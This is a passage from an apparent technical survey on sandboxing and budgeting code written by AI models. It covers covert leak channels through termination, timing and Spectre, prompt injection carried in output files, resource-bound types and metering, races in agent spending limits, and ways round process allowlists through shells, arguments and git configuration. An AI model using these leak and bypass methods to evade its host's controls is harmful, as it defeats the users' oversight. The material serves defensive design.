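Even if no secret can reach the report, a program can leak one bit of a secret by finishing when the bit is 0 and looping forever when it is 1. Anyone who learns whether the run finished knows the bit. Most information-flow guarantees permit this leak, including the one Garby and colleagues prove. Researchers call such guarantees termination-insensitive.

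Leaking one bit may not matter, but a program that tests a different bit of a 128-bit key in each run reveals the whole key in 128 runs if the channel is noiseless. Without the leak, an attacker would have to guess among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. CaMeL is vulnerable to this because its retry loop lies outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop can repeat the leak any number of times. Randori's model instead tests its program on artificial data until it works, so the error messages it receives contain no real data.

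An outsider who can distinguish more than two outcomes learns more from each run. With k equally usable outcomes, a noiseless run reveals log₂ k bits:

| What the outsider can distinguish | Outcomes | Bits per run | Runs for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program finished | 2 | 1 | 128 |
| Success, an error, out of time or out of memory | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| Finishing times in 32 separate steps | 32 | 5 | 26 |

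The middle row shows that budgets also create signals. A program can use up its 5 seconds of processor time to send one message and its 256 MB of memory to send another. Noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it. If the outsider misreads 11% of the bits in the first row, each run still leaks about half a bit, so leaking the key takes roughly 256 runs with good error correction.

The host can give the same message for every kind of failure and release every result at a fixed time after the start. Each run then leaks at most one bit, whether the code succeeded or failed, so a limit of ten runs on the same data caps the leak at ten bits. TACIT also hides this bit from the model for code inside its Classified wrapper by making a failure look like success.

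### Speculative execution and clocks

All the guarantees so far assume that a program can read only the memory its language allows, but modern processors undermine that assumption. When a program reaches a check, such as whether a position lies inside a list, the processor predicts the outcome and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work may have left data in its cache, a small store of recently used memory. Later reads of that data are slightly faster, and a program that measures the difference can work out what the processor read.

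Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, studied this problem in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. They concluded that untrusted code could read all the memory in its own process, whatever the language forbids. Their JavaScript tests leaked more than 10 bytes per second with a low-resolution clock. At that rate, leaking a 128-bit key takes less than two seconds once the program has found it in memory, which is within the sales program's 5 seconds. A wrapper type or a private variable doesn't help, because it hides the secret only from the language's operations.

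The program needs a clock to read the signal, which is a good reason to treat clocks as a capability. In AILANG, for example, the clock has its own effect label, which the sales program doesn't need. Runtimes that must offer a clock can make it less precise, but Mcilroy and colleagues show that this only slows the leak. In their example, a cache hit and a miss differ by 3 nanoseconds, while the clock counts in 1,000-nanosecond steps. Repeating the operation about 330 times makes the difference visible. A program can also build its own clock if one thread counts continuously in memory that another can read. Withholding clocks also doesn't stop an outsider from timing the whole run.

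Blocking the guesses in software with one barrier made V8 2.8 times slower on a standard benchmark. Other methods caused slowdowns of only 10% to 19% but covered fewer cases. The researchers found no effective software defence against one variant of the attack. An engineer also accidentally removed some protections by adding an optimisation to V8's compiler. Chrome first made its timers coarser and disabled shared memory between threads, then switched to putting code from different sites in separate processes. However, *Spectre Attacks* (2018) lists process separation among the defences that speculative execution weakens. A host that runs model-written code in its own process should assume that the code may be able to read any secret in that process's memory.

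### Output that another program executes

The sales program can also do harm through a report that contains no secrets. Its policy forbids network access, but the program that displays report.md may load images from the internet, so an image link in the report can make it contact an attacker's server. A cell in the results may contain a formula that runs when the user opens them in a spreadsheet, and a sentence in the report may be a prompt injection that affects another agent reading it. In each case the sales program only writes text, and a program with more authority acts on it.

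Tests of agents may not count this kind of harm. When Costa and colleagues inspected the attacks on FIDES, they set aside those that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking a secret. The changed text still reaches its next reader, as with the planted hotel review in the tests of TACIT.

Garby and colleagues observed data acting as a program in CaMeL. With the label checks off, the planning model received a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. It wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool and called that tool. The planning model never read the file, but the file's author could still choose the agent's actions. Two attacks succeeded this way.

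LLMEffect's typestate rule addresses this danger when the text passes from a model to a database or shell within one program. The rule can't track the text once it is saved in an ordinary Markdown file, because the file doesn't store its labels. The next program to open report.md therefore has to treat it as untrusted, for instance by displaying it without loading remote content.

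## How can a limit be set on how much a program does?

The policy limits the sales program to one start of git, ten file writes, 5 seconds of processor time and 256 MB of memory. Effect sets and data labels can't express any of these limits.

If a checker proves before a program starts that it will stay within its declared budget, enforcing the limit adds no work to the run and never stops the program halfway through. Few programs come with such a proof, so most limits rely on metering, which counts what the program uses as it runs and stops it at the limit.

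### A bound derived from types

Crary and Weirich noted in *Resource Bound Certification* (2000) that systems that check untrusted code for memory safety before it runs usually left out running time. Their type system can specify and certify a bound on resource use. The bound may depend on a function's arguments, so a function can be allowed more time for a longer list. *Static Prediction of Heap Space Usage for First-Order Functional Programs* (Hofmann and Jost, 2003) introduced a way to infer bounds automatically for memory use that grows in proportion to the size of the data. Later researchers extended the method to other resources and other kinds of growth.

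The method treats cost as something the program prepays. Each element of a list carries some credits, and every costly operation spends them. Chu, Guo and Hoffmann (2026), in *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*, mark costs with an operation called tick, where tick(1) spends one credit. Suppose the sales program writes one file per region:

```
fun saveAll(reports) {
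  match reports {
    []        => ()
    r :: rest => { tick(1); save(r); saveAll(rest) }
  }
}
```

The checker doesn't know how many credits the function needs, so it gives each list element q credits and each call p extra credits. It then writes down what each branch requires:

```
empty list     spends nothing                     p ≥ 0
r :: rest      has p + q, spends 1,
               and must pass p to the next call   p + q ≥ 1 + p

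smallest solution                                 p = 0,  q = 1
bound for n reports                               p + q·n = n
```

The program makes at most one write per regional report. If it also writes an overview, n regions need at most n + 1 writes, so a limit of ten writes allows nine regions.

A solver for linear inequalities finds the smallest p and q, but checking a proposed solution only takes substitution. This suits code from an untrusted source, because the model could supply p and q and the user's checker would still reject values that don't satisfy the inequalities. However, the check assumes the ticks are correct. If saveAll left out tick(1), its bound would be zero, just as a missing effect label makes an impure function look pure. For untrusted code, the ticks therefore belong inside library functions such as save, which the model doesn't write.

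A program can give memory back after using it, unlike file writes. Hofmann and Jost's types therefore relate the memory available before a call to the size of the argument, and the memory available afterwards to the size of the result. *Resource Guarantees and PCC* (Stark, 2007) gives an example of a function that reverses a list by reusing each cell of the old list for the new one, so it needs no additional list cells, however long the list is.

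### Why many programs get no useful bound

The value of n in the bound n + 1 depends on the CSV file. The checker can show that there are no more regions than rows, so for a file with 5,000 rows the proved bound is 5,001 writes, although the company may have only four regions. A user who insists on a proof of at most ten writes must reject this harmless program.

A function may also have several correct bounds. Chu and colleagues discuss a function that steps through two lists together and stops at the end of the shorter one. With lists of 1,000 and 10 elements, it takes 10 steps. Putting one credit on each element of the first list gives a bound of 1,000, putting it on each element of the second gives 10, and putting half a credit on each element of both gives 505. Their system keeps the condition that the credits per element for the two lists add up to at least one, and at each call it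 chooses the solution that gives the lowest bound.

The tool cannot find a bound for every program, because the general problem is undecidable and some programs, such as a server that runs until somebody stops it, have no bound. The tool must also support every language feature the program uses, such as exceptions, which the sales program may throw when it meets a malformed number. Chu and colleagues knew of no earlier analysis that fully handled an exception caught in a different function from the one that threw it. They tested their own analysis on 20 programs with exceptions or effects, 14 of which existing techniques could not analyse.

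In this method, an exception can pass unused credits to its handler. Suppose a loop starts with five credits, one for each element of a list, and an exception stops it after three elements. If the handler needs one credit, the two left over are enough, and the bound stays at five. An analysis that added the handler's credit to the loop's five would give a bound of six.

Converting a proven limit on ticks into a limit in seconds also requires measurement. Counts of this kind can match running time up to a constant factor, but that factor depends on the machine.

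Declared and metered budgets can work together. Aspinall, Maier and Stark designed a small language for programs that reserve resources in blocks, such as permission to send a batch of messages. The program normally tracks its resource use as it runs. If a static proof shows that it can never exceed what it has reserved, the compiler can leave out the tracking code. They proved that their bulk-messaging application can never exceed its reservation.

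### Lex's sum and its counter

Lex lets a programmer put a number in a function's signature, as in `[budget(10)]`. Before the program runs, Lex's policy code adds up these numbers across all the program's functions, without checking which functions call which, and blocks the run if the total exceeds the operator's ceiling.

The sum can be too low, because a function marked 10 adds only 10 even if a loop calls it 100 times and it uses 1,000 in total. It can also be too high, because a function that is never called still adds its full amount. In an older version of Lex, the code that handles budget operations during a run did nothing, so this sum was the only control.

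The newer Lex handler keeps a shared counter that starts at the ceiling. Before each call to a function marked with a number, the runtime subtracts that number from the counter. If too little remains, the call fails before the function starts. With a ceiling of 500, the 51st call to a function marked 10 fails, but the effects of the first 50 remain. If the operator sets no ceiling, the runtime does not apply this limit.

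Lex's acceptance tests show that the number in a function's annotation is the amount counted against the ceiling each time the function is called. Unlike a resource-bound type, it doesn't limit how much the function's body may use. In one test program, the functions step and run_twice are both marked 10, and run_twice calls step twice. The type checker accepts this although the two calls use 20. Under a ceiling of 15, the second call to step fails. Another function, also marked 10, calls step once and succeeds under the same ceiling, so the runtime evidently doesn't count the host's initial call.

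The tests also confirm that a function without an annotation counts as zero toward the budget, so it is allowed even when the ceiling is zero. If the model writes both the functions and their annotations, it can leave the annotations out. The budget restrains a hostile program only if someone else wrote the annotated functions and the program can't perform the same operations in a way that uses less of the budget.

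### Fuel and interruption in WebAssembly

A counter inside the runtime avoids this weakness because the untrusted program doesn't decide how much each operation counts toward the limit. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that a host application can run in isolation. Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, offers two ways to stop a program that runs too long.

The first is fuel, a number of units that the host gives the program. Wasmtime's compiler adds code that uses up fuel as instructions execute, and most instructions use one unit. When the fuel runs out, the program stops with an error, or pauses if the host has arranged to resume it later. Fuel is deterministic, so a program given the same input and the same amount of fuel stops at the same place each time, which makes failures easy to reproduce.

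In Wasmtime's other method, the host increases a shared counter at regular intervals, say every 10 milliseconds, and sets a deadline for the program. The compiled code compares the counter with the deadline at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop. This takes less work than tracking every instruction, but the program may stop at a different place each time it runs.

Both methods rely on checks inside the compiled program. If the program calls a host function that waits for a slow disk, no WebAssembly instructions run during the wait, so neither check runs. The host function therefore needs its own time limit. Lex's sleep operation has the same problem. Lex caps each sleep at 60 seconds, but a program can still call the operation repeatedly.

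### Gas and the wrong prices

Ethereum is a network of computers that all run the same small programs, called smart contracts. Since one endless loop would occupy every machine, the network charges for each instruction in units called gas. A transaction uses a base amount of gas plus the gas for each instruction it runs, and the sender sets the maximum. If a transaction runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee. It can undo them because they exist only in the network's own records. If a sales program runs out of budget after its sixth file write, the budget does not undo the writes it has already made.

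The prices are fixed, so somebody has to estimate the resources each instruction uses. Ethereum initially set the price too low for EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another contract's code and usually has to read it from disk. Perez and Livshits recount in *Broken Metre* that it cost only 20 gas when an attacker flooded the network with transactions that used it many times. Ethereum then raised the price to 700. Ignoring other charges, a million gas paid for about 50,000 lookups before the change and about 1,430 after it. Ethereum also started charging for the instruction that deletes a contract, which had been free, after attackers abused it.

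These repairs corrected the gas charges for individual operations. In a 2020 paper, Perez and Livshits found very little correlation between gas and measured use of either processor time or memory, mainly because storage accounted for most of the gas charged. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate programs, to search for contracts that ran slowly relative to the gas they used. On average, the contracts it found used gas on the order of 100 times more slowly than typical contracts.

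Ethereum changed its prices again in April 2021. The first access to another account within a transaction now costs 2,600 gas, and later accesses cost 100 because the data is already in memory. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) argues that such prices should be based on repeated measurement instead of staying constant.

Better measurement can't fully solve the problem, because one number has to represent several resources. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 on Ethereum and on Base, a related network. Writing to storage used 34.9% of execution gas on Ethereum, while on Base reading from storage used 29.2% and computation used 24.3%. Ethereum's mix also shifted as its limit on gas per block doubled during the year. Relative prices that suit one mix may therefore be wrong for another.

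Lex's single counter has the same limitation. Suppose a file write counts w toward the ceiling and starting git counts g. To allow ten writes and one start of git, the ceiling must be at least 10w + g. To refuse a second start of git, 2g must exceed the ceiling, so g must be greater than 10w. To refuse an eleventh write, 11w must exceed the ceiling, so w must be greater than g. No positive values of w and g satisfy both conditions, so the sales policy needs separate counters.

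Some newer systems set separate limits for different resources. MegaETH, an Ethereum-compatible network, limits data size, storage updates, computation and growth of stored state separately. If a contract called by another contract exceeds its own share, only that call fails and the caller can continue, but exceeding a limit for the whole transaction stops the transaction. Harn, a programming language for agents, counts tool calls and database queries separately, so a function may declare up to 20 tool calls and 50 database queries. Harn increases the count before each operation and refuses the first one over the limit.

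### Process limits and control groups

A program written in Python or C may have no runtime that meters it, but the Linux kernel can still measure the resources it uses. Linux can set limits on a single process, or use control groups to limit a set of processes together.

| Control | What the kernel counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Process limit on processor time | Seconds spent computing | A warning signal, then forced termination |
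| Process limit on address space | Memory addresses reserved | The next request for memory fails |
| Process limit on file size | The size of a file the process writes | The write fails, usually ending the process |
| Control group, memory | Memory in use by the whole group | The kernel tries to free some, then kills a process |
| Control group, processor | Time used in each short period | The group waits for the next period |
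| Control group, processes | Processes and threads alive at once | Starting another one fails |

A child process inherits its parent's limits, but its processor time starts from zero. If the sales program has a limit of 5 seconds and starts 20 helpers, the helpers can use another 100 seconds between them. A control group counts the processor time of the program, git and all their descendants together.

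However, the group's processor limit restricts only the rate of use. A setting of 50 milliseconds in every 100 lets the group use half a processor forever. To enforce a total of 5 seconds, a supervising process has to check the group's accumulated processor time at intervals and kill the group when it reaches 5 seconds. The process limit can't enforce "git once" either, because it restricts how many processes are alive at once, and a program can start git a thousand times, one copy after another. Enforcing that rule requires counting starts, as Wang and Zheng's supervisor does.

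None of these limits stops a program that is waiting, for example on a file, because it uses almost no processor time. The user therefore also needs a limit on elapsed time, which a supervisor can enforce with an ordinary timer. Which time to count depends on the job. Docker's agent software counts only the time that agents spend working, so that a user who leaves a session open during a break doesn't use up the budget.

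### Budgets that a program must hold

The limits above apply to a process or a group, and a program can use resources within them without presenting a capability. Some operating systems instead represent processor time and storage as capabilities, so a program can't run or store anything unless it has been given a budget.

KeyKOS, a commercial operating system begun in the 1970s, limited programs' execution time and storage with meters and space banks. A program needed a meter to execute. Each meter drew on a parent meter, and when one ran out, the kernel invoked a program called its keeper, which could add time or leave the metered program stopped. A space bank supplied storage. Its holder could create a smaller bank with a limit and give it to another program. Destroying the smaller bank recovered all the storage it had supplied. A user could therefore run the sales program on its own bank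 and meter, then reclaim all the storage without knowing what the program had created.

seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness, has scheduling contexts in its extension for time-sensitive systems. A scheduling context is a capability that combines a budget with a period, such as 5 milliseconds in every 100. A thread without one can't run, and a thread that has used up its budget waits until the kernel refills it. A server can run on a caller's scheduling context while handling that caller's request, which charges the work to the caller. This addresses a common gap in accounting, where a program with a small allowance asks a more privileged program to do the expensive part. Like the control group's processor limit, a scheduling context restricts a rate and leaves the total open.

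A system that lets agents delegate work must also settle whose allowance the work uses. *Concordat* (2026) describes a library for language-model agents that splits the delegating agent's allowance. If an agent with 60 units gives a helper 20, it keeps 40, so no unit can be used twice. Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so the same agent could give a helper minus 40 units and keep 100, which made the budget worthless against a hostile agent. The next version requires every amount to be finite and non-negative, and it doesn't let a helper have an unlimited budget for anything its parent agent has a limited budget for.

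Harn starts a nested run's call count at zero rather than splitting the outer run's count, and it restores the outer count when the nested run ends. For example, if an outer run has made one of its five allowed tool calls and a nested run then attempts two more, the outer count is still one afterwards. A limit on the whole job has to count nested calls at both levels. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that does this by counting each operation against the acting process and all its ancestors.

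A type system can also prevent a budget from being used twice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) represents a spending allowance as a Rust value that code can move or split but cannot copy. The compiler rejects a program that gives the same budget to two workers or keeps using a budget after splitting it. Ordinary arithmetic at run time still checks spending against the limit.

### Four workers and one remaining call

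Suppose a program is allowed to make ten calls to a paid service and has made nine. Four workers run at the same time, and each reads the count, makes a call if the count is below ten, and then adds one to it.

| Step | Count | What the workers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | All four read the count and see that one call is left |
| 2 | 9 | All four make their calls |
| 3 | 13 | Each adds one to the count |

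Every worker followed the rule, but the total could still exceed the limit because other workers could spend between one worker's check of the count and its update. In general, n workers that each spend up to m units can overshoot the limit by almost n × m units.

Reservation closes the gap. A worker checks the budget and sets aside its share in one indivisible step, which no other worker can interrupt:

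```
in one step:    if used + reserved + estimate > limit, refuse
                otherwise add estimate to reserved
then:           make the call
in one step:    subtract estimate from reserved
                add the actual cost to used
```

With nine calls used, the first worker computes 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 and goes ahead. The second computes 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 and stops, as do the other two, so the total never exceeds ten. Lex prevents the same kind of overrun by subtracting each call's amount from its run-time counter in a single processor operation, which succeeds only if no other worker has changed the counter in the meantime. Lex doesn't add any of that amount back if the call fails.

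Khan tested the error with a real model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and three workers that shared a limit of 60 cost units. Each call used 23 units.

| Method | Limit | Calls made | Spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record afterwards | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Reservation with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split by type | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
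| Budget split by type | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The model ran at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so Khan treats the 30 runs as one demonstration repeated. They show how the error occurs but not how often it happens in practice. The locked version, written in ordinary Python, kept to the limit as well as the Rust versions did. Khan claims that the types stop the faulty version from compiling, so keeping to the limit no longer depends on a programmer remembering the lock.

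The table also shows that reservation can block calls that would have fitted the budget. Each worker had to reserve 31 units because it couldn't know the exact price in advance. Two calls at 23 units each would have fitted under the budget of 60, but two reservations of 31 did not. Splitting the budget was stricter still, since each worker got 20 units and none could start. With Khan's default estimates, the amount reserved averaged about six times a call's actual cost, though the median was 2.5 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the estimate close to the real cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

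Reserving each call's estimated cost keeps the total within the limit only if no call costs more than its estimate. With some models, the provider charges for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's own controls as the main limit for these models.

A crash between the two indivisible steps leaves an unsettled reservation. *Agent libOS* releases it if the runtime can establish that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount. This errs toward overcounting usage, but it can't undo an operation that took place before the crash, such as sending an email.

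### Spending limits on agents

Many limits on agents don't reserve anything. In its Copilot documentation, GitHub calls a session limit a "soft cap" because the software checks usage after each model call returns. If the limit is 30 credits and 29 have been used, a response that costs 4 brings the total to 33. The runtime then blocks the next call until the user decides whether to continue. This is reasonable protection against a runaway bill, because a few extra credits hardly matter, but a limit on payments or deletions can't work this way.

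*Concordat* reduces the overshoot by setting each response's maximum length to the number of tokens left. But its runtime has no model prices, so the application has to record the dollar amounts itself, and version 0.0.3 kept running after the dollar budget had reached zero.

A limit may also count something other than what the user cares about. Khan ran an agent that kept retrying a failed task and compared five existing tools under a fixed spending limit. Three were agent frameworks that capped the number of steps or turns, such as at 5 or 20. All five exceeded the spending limit in all 30 runs. The step caps may have worked as designed, since a limited number of steps can still cost any amount if each step sends more text to the model.

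Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the collection shows that these failures recur in independently developed software, but not how common they are. For one agent working alone, a four-line Python counter kept to the limit as well as the Rust library did. For untrusted code, it matters more where the counter is stored. A model-written program that shares a Python process with its counter can reset it, so the count should be kept in another process, the runtime or the kernel.

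Docker's cost limit applies to one session, and each new session gets a fresh budget. A program that can start sessions can therefore spend the limit repeatedly, unless a second limit covers the user's whole account.

### Harm within the budget

Budgets work best when harm grows with how much a program does or uses. Halving a spending limit halves the largest possible bill, and a memory limit keeps the rest of the machine usable. But a single operation can cause other kinds of harm. If the user has only one copy of last year's report, the first of ten permitted writes can destroy it.

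A small message can also carry several secrets. A 100-byte message contains 800 bits, enough for six 128-bit keys. Limiting the program to one short message therefore protects a large customer database fairly well but does little to protect a password. A program that sends no messages can still leak information by choosing which budget to exhaust.

*Agent libOS* uses budgets to limit how much permitted work may run, but having budget left never authorises an operation. If an operation could do serious harm the first time it runs, the user needs to forbid it or approve the particular instance. For example, the sales policy lets git start only once, but that limit doesn't restrict what git does after it starts.

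## What changes when the program may start other programs?

When the sales program calls `runProgram`, the operating system starts git as a separate process. The type checker examined only the sales program. Git is mostly C code that a different compiler translated before the model produced any code. The git process normally runs under the user's account, with all the user's permissions.

Types don't cross the boundary between the two processes. The sales program gives git a list of strings as arguments, some environment variables and a current directory. It gets back text and a number that indicates success or failure. None of these can carry an effect set or a capture set. If a compiler and a language runtime enforce the policy on the sales program, most of the rules don't apply to git:

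| Rule for the sales program | Does it restrict git? |
|---|---|
| Read files under /data | No, git can read any file the user can read |
| Write files under /out | No, git can write wherever the user can |
| No network | No, git contacts other machines as part of its ordinary work |
| At most 10 file writes | No, the runtime counts only the sales program's own writes |
| 256 MB of memory | Only if a control group covers both processes |

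The label `spawn` in an effect set stands for everything the started program can do, as the Mojo proposal assumes. An allowlist makes the label more precise but adds each listed program to the trusted base.

### Deno's run permission

Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, gives a program no access to files, the network or other programs unless the user grants it. A user could start a TypeScript version of the sales program like this:

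```
deno run --allow-read=/data --allow-write=/out --allow-run=git report.ts
```

The command grants no network access, so `report.ts` can't open a connection itself. But Deno's *Permissions* explains that child processes run independently of the permissions granted to their parent, and that allowing them "essentially invalidates the Deno security sandbox". The command lets `report.ts` start only git, but Deno doesn't restrict what git does once it is running.

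Deno's *Security and permissions* guide recommends treating the run permission as full access when deciding whether to trust a program. It warns especially against allowing `deno` itself, because a restricted script could then start a second copy of Deno with every permission. It gives the same warning about native libraries, which run as machine code inside the Deno process and can make system calls directly.

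Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. If a program may start an executable and write to the directory that contains it, the program can replace the executable and run the replacement. The sales policy avoids this as long as nobody keeps allowed programs under /out.

### Matching a name, a path, a hash or the arguments

An allowlist has to identify the program that may start, and there are several ways to do so:

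| What the list matches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A name, such as git | Which file of that name runs |
| A full path, such as /usr/bin/git | Whether somebody has replaced the file |
| A hash of the file's contents | The configuration, libraries and other programs that the file uses |
| The program and its arguments | The environment, the configuration and any argument the rule doesn't cover |

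The operating system usually finds a program by searching a list of directories for its name. If an attacker has put a file called `git` in a directory that comes early in the search, that file runs. ilo, a language meant for code written by AI agents, accepts a command if the last part of its path is on the allowlist. Listing `ls` therefore permits `/usr/bin/ls`, and listing `git` would permit a file called `git` in any directory, including one the program can write to. Lex's allowlist also appears to work by name. Comments in lex-runtime's *policy.rs* describe comparing the requested command with the last part of each entry, so listing `/usr/bin/git` may not restrict the command to that directory.

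proc_jail, a library for Rust and Python that restricts how agents start programs, uses full paths. It first follows any symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and then compares the result with its list. According to proc_jail's *Security*, an attacker who can write to the file system could still swap the file between the check and the start. Mounting program directories as read-only prevents this.

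A hash detects replacement as long as the system runs the same file it hashed. The Racket documentation describes a function that accepts a list of trusted executables identified by hash, along with a list of permitted environment variables and limits on time and memory. The operator has to add a new hash whenever git is upgraded, and the hash doesn't cover the files git reads after it starts.

### Lex's process list

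In Lex, if an operator grants the `proc` effect, which covers starting programs, but leaves the list of allowed programs empty, any program can start. An empty list of effects, by contrast, allows only pure code to run.

| `proc` effect | List of programs | What the Lex program may start |
|---|---|---|
| Not granted | Empty | Nothing |
| Granted | Empty | Any program |
| Granted | git | Only git |

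Comments in lex-runtime describe the middle case, where the list is empty, as an escape hatch acceptable only for trusted code. This behavior is deliberate, since one test confirms that a program can run `echo` with an empty list. Another test lists only `echo` and confirms that Lex blocks `whoami`.

This default makes editing the list risky. Suppose an operator has listed only git and later deletes the entry because the sales program no longer needs it. If the operator forgets to withdraw `proc` too, the sales program can start any program instead of only git. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, the same mistake would cause a refusal.

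In ilo, an empty value for the run permission blocks every program, which is safer. But if an operator leaves the permission out, ilo lets code start any program, even when the operator has restricted other permissions. ilo's guide includes a recipe that limits reading to /data and writing to /tmp. By the guide's rules, a program started that way can still use the network and start any other program, which it can use to write outside /tmp.

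Lex also leaves checking the arguments to the caller, as documented in its comments. This is reasonable when a careful programmer writes the calling code. In the sales example, the model's program is the caller, so no trusted code checks the arguments unless the host puts its own function between that program and Lex's operation for starting processes.

### Interpreters and arguments

An interpreter, such as Python or a shell, runs whatever program it receives. If an allowlist includes one, the model's code can write a second program in that language and run it without any type check. The list then permits almost everything the user can do.

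Some programs can run other commands even though they are not obviously interpreters. The build tool `make` runs shell commands from a file, and tools that set up a development environment typically run any command placed after their own name. Claude Code's documentation warns that a rule allowing such a tool also covers whatever command follows. proc_jail refuses known shells and interpreters by default, even if the operator has put them on the allowlist. It recognises them from a built-in list of names, so it can miss a renamed copy or a version with a different name.

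An ordinary program can also start other programs if it is given certain arguments. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. Suppose the sales program ran git with a revision name from the CSV file. If the name began with a dash, git might treat it as an option, and some of git's options make it run another program. This is called argument injection. It doesn't require a bug in git, because the option works as documented.

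Many programs treat a separate argument of two dashes (`--`) as the end of the options, and proc_jail can insert it automatically. According to its documentation, this is a best effort because some programs ignore the convention. Git uses the two dashes to separate revisions from file names, so a revision name placed before them could still be read as an option.

### Environment variables and configuration files

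A child process normally inherits its parent's environment variables, which can change what the child does even when its path and arguments are fixed. Some variables make the system load an extra library into a program as it starts. Others set where Python looks for modules or which repository git uses.

Configuration files can have the same effect. Git's manual warns that some configuration options and hooks (scripts that git runs at certain points) may execute arbitrary shell commands. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its configuration or hooks, so it is generally safe to clone untrusted content and inspect its history. It isn't safe to run git in a directory whose repository files came from an untrusted source, as when a user receives /data as an archive that includes the hidden `.git` directory.

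Git's developers can't simply remove this behaviour, which a contributor to the Git mailing list describes as a key way for users to customise Git. It also affects commands that seem only to read, such as `git status`, which may start a program that monitors files for changes if the configuration names one, according to a patch discussed on the same list. The patch would make Git ignore repositories hidden inside other repositories, which do arrive with an ordinary clone, unless the user points to them explicitly.

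According to Git's documentation, git by default refuses to read the configuration of a repository that belongs to another user. This doesn't protect against the sales program, which runs under the user's account, so any file it creates belongs to that user. If git ran in /out, where the program may write, the program could supply the configuration that git reads.

Checking the hooks directory for scripts is no longer enough either, because users can now define hooks in configuration files, for one repository or for all of them (GitHub, *Highlights from Git 2.54*, 2026). Git developer brian m. carlson has suggested a setting that would restrict which external programs a repository's own configuration can start. This would be better than searching for each dangerous option.

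### Shell parsing and coding agents

A shell turns a line of text into one or more commands. It also replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards and redirects output to files. If a program inserts a file name from the CSV into such a line, and the name contains a character that separates commands, the shell runs the rest of the name as a second command. An allowlist that checks only the first word of the line doesn't detect the second command.

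Coding agents often run commands through a shell, so they have to interpret the command line before applying their rules. OpenAI's Codex compares rules with the beginning of a command's argument list. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that when a script consists only of plain words joined by simple operators, Codex splits it into separate commands, checks each one and applies the strictest result. If the script uses variables, wildcards, redirection or loops, Codex checks the whole script as a single call to the shell. This prevents a rule that allows one harmless command from approving a complicated script that contains it. Claude Code also splits compound commands, and it doesn't treat a command it can't fully parse as read-only.

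The vendors acknowledge the limits of such rules in their own documentation:

- Claude Code's documentation explains that a deny rule for a command isn't a security boundary around the program, and that patterns for restricting arguments are fragile.
- Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that a command can match an approval rule and still have unsafe effects.
- OpenAI labels its rules experimental and advises users to review any rule that Codex proposes before accepting it.

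A rule that misses a different spelling of a command may be harmless if it approves the command but dangerous if it prohibits it. In OpenAI's example, placing an option before the subcommand stops the command from matching the rule. Codex then applies its normal restrictions if the rule was an approval, but the command escapes the rule if it was a prohibition. Claude Code's documentation describes this problem for a rule against `git push`, which doesn't match a push with an option before the subcommand. GitHub's examples for Copilot's command-line agent include a rule that allows every git command except push. Even if that rule caught every push, it would leave git's other ways of starting programs available.

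"Allow" also means different things in different tools. In Deno, a program that isn't on the list can't start. In Codex, an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without asking the user, so adding an entry removes a protection. OpenAI uses such rules internally for common harmless commands, to avoid interrupting engineers. A user who copies this approach for untrusted code should keep the list very short.

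### Repairs

The simplest fix is to start programs without a shell. The host gives the operating system a path and a list of arguments, so a separator inside an argument is an ordinary character. proc_jail always works this way. It doesn't support Windows, where a new process receives its arguments as one string and each program splits that string in its own way.

An argument schema describes the arguments a program may receive, such as its subcommand, its options and the number of other arguments. In its example for git, the proc_jail library accepts only the subcommand `status`, with at most two options from a short list and no other arguments. This prevents argument injection, but `git status` can still start a monitoring program named in the repository's configuration. A schema therefore has to be combined with control over the configuration.

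The new program should receive only the environment variables it needs. proc_jail passes none by default and always removes several dangerous ones. processkit, another Rust library, can clear the environment and copy only named variables. Its documentation also recommends giving the program's full path whenever the caller sets a working directory, because operating systems differ in where they look for a relative path.

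A host can often replace a general command with a narrow function. Claude Code's documentation suggests blocking download programs such as `curl` and letting the agent use a built-in tool that fetches pages only from approved domains. The tool receives an address instead of a command line, so there are no options or shell syntax to misinterpret. But it restricts network access only if the agent has no other way to reach the network, and a general shell provides other ways.

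None of these measures controls what a program starts later. proc_jail restricts only the program it launches directly, and if that program runs too long, proc_jail kills it but not the processes it has started. Restrictions that child processes inherit also cover those later programs. On Linux, for example, Landlock's rules apply to any process the restricted one creates. Claude Code's sandbox also covers a command's child processes, according to a University of Vermont guide.

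The location of the check also matters. If a model-written Python program is supposed to start git through proc_jail, it can still bypass proc_jail and start other programs with the standard library. The check has to be in another process, or the program has to be written in a language that gives it no other way to start other programs.

### A narrower permission for git

The sales program needs only the revision of the data. It doesn't need to choose a program, write arguments or read anything else in the repository. The host can therefore replace `runProgram` with a function that takes no arguments:

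```
Before    runProgram   : (String, List[String]) →{spawn} String
After     dataRevision : () →{revision} String
```

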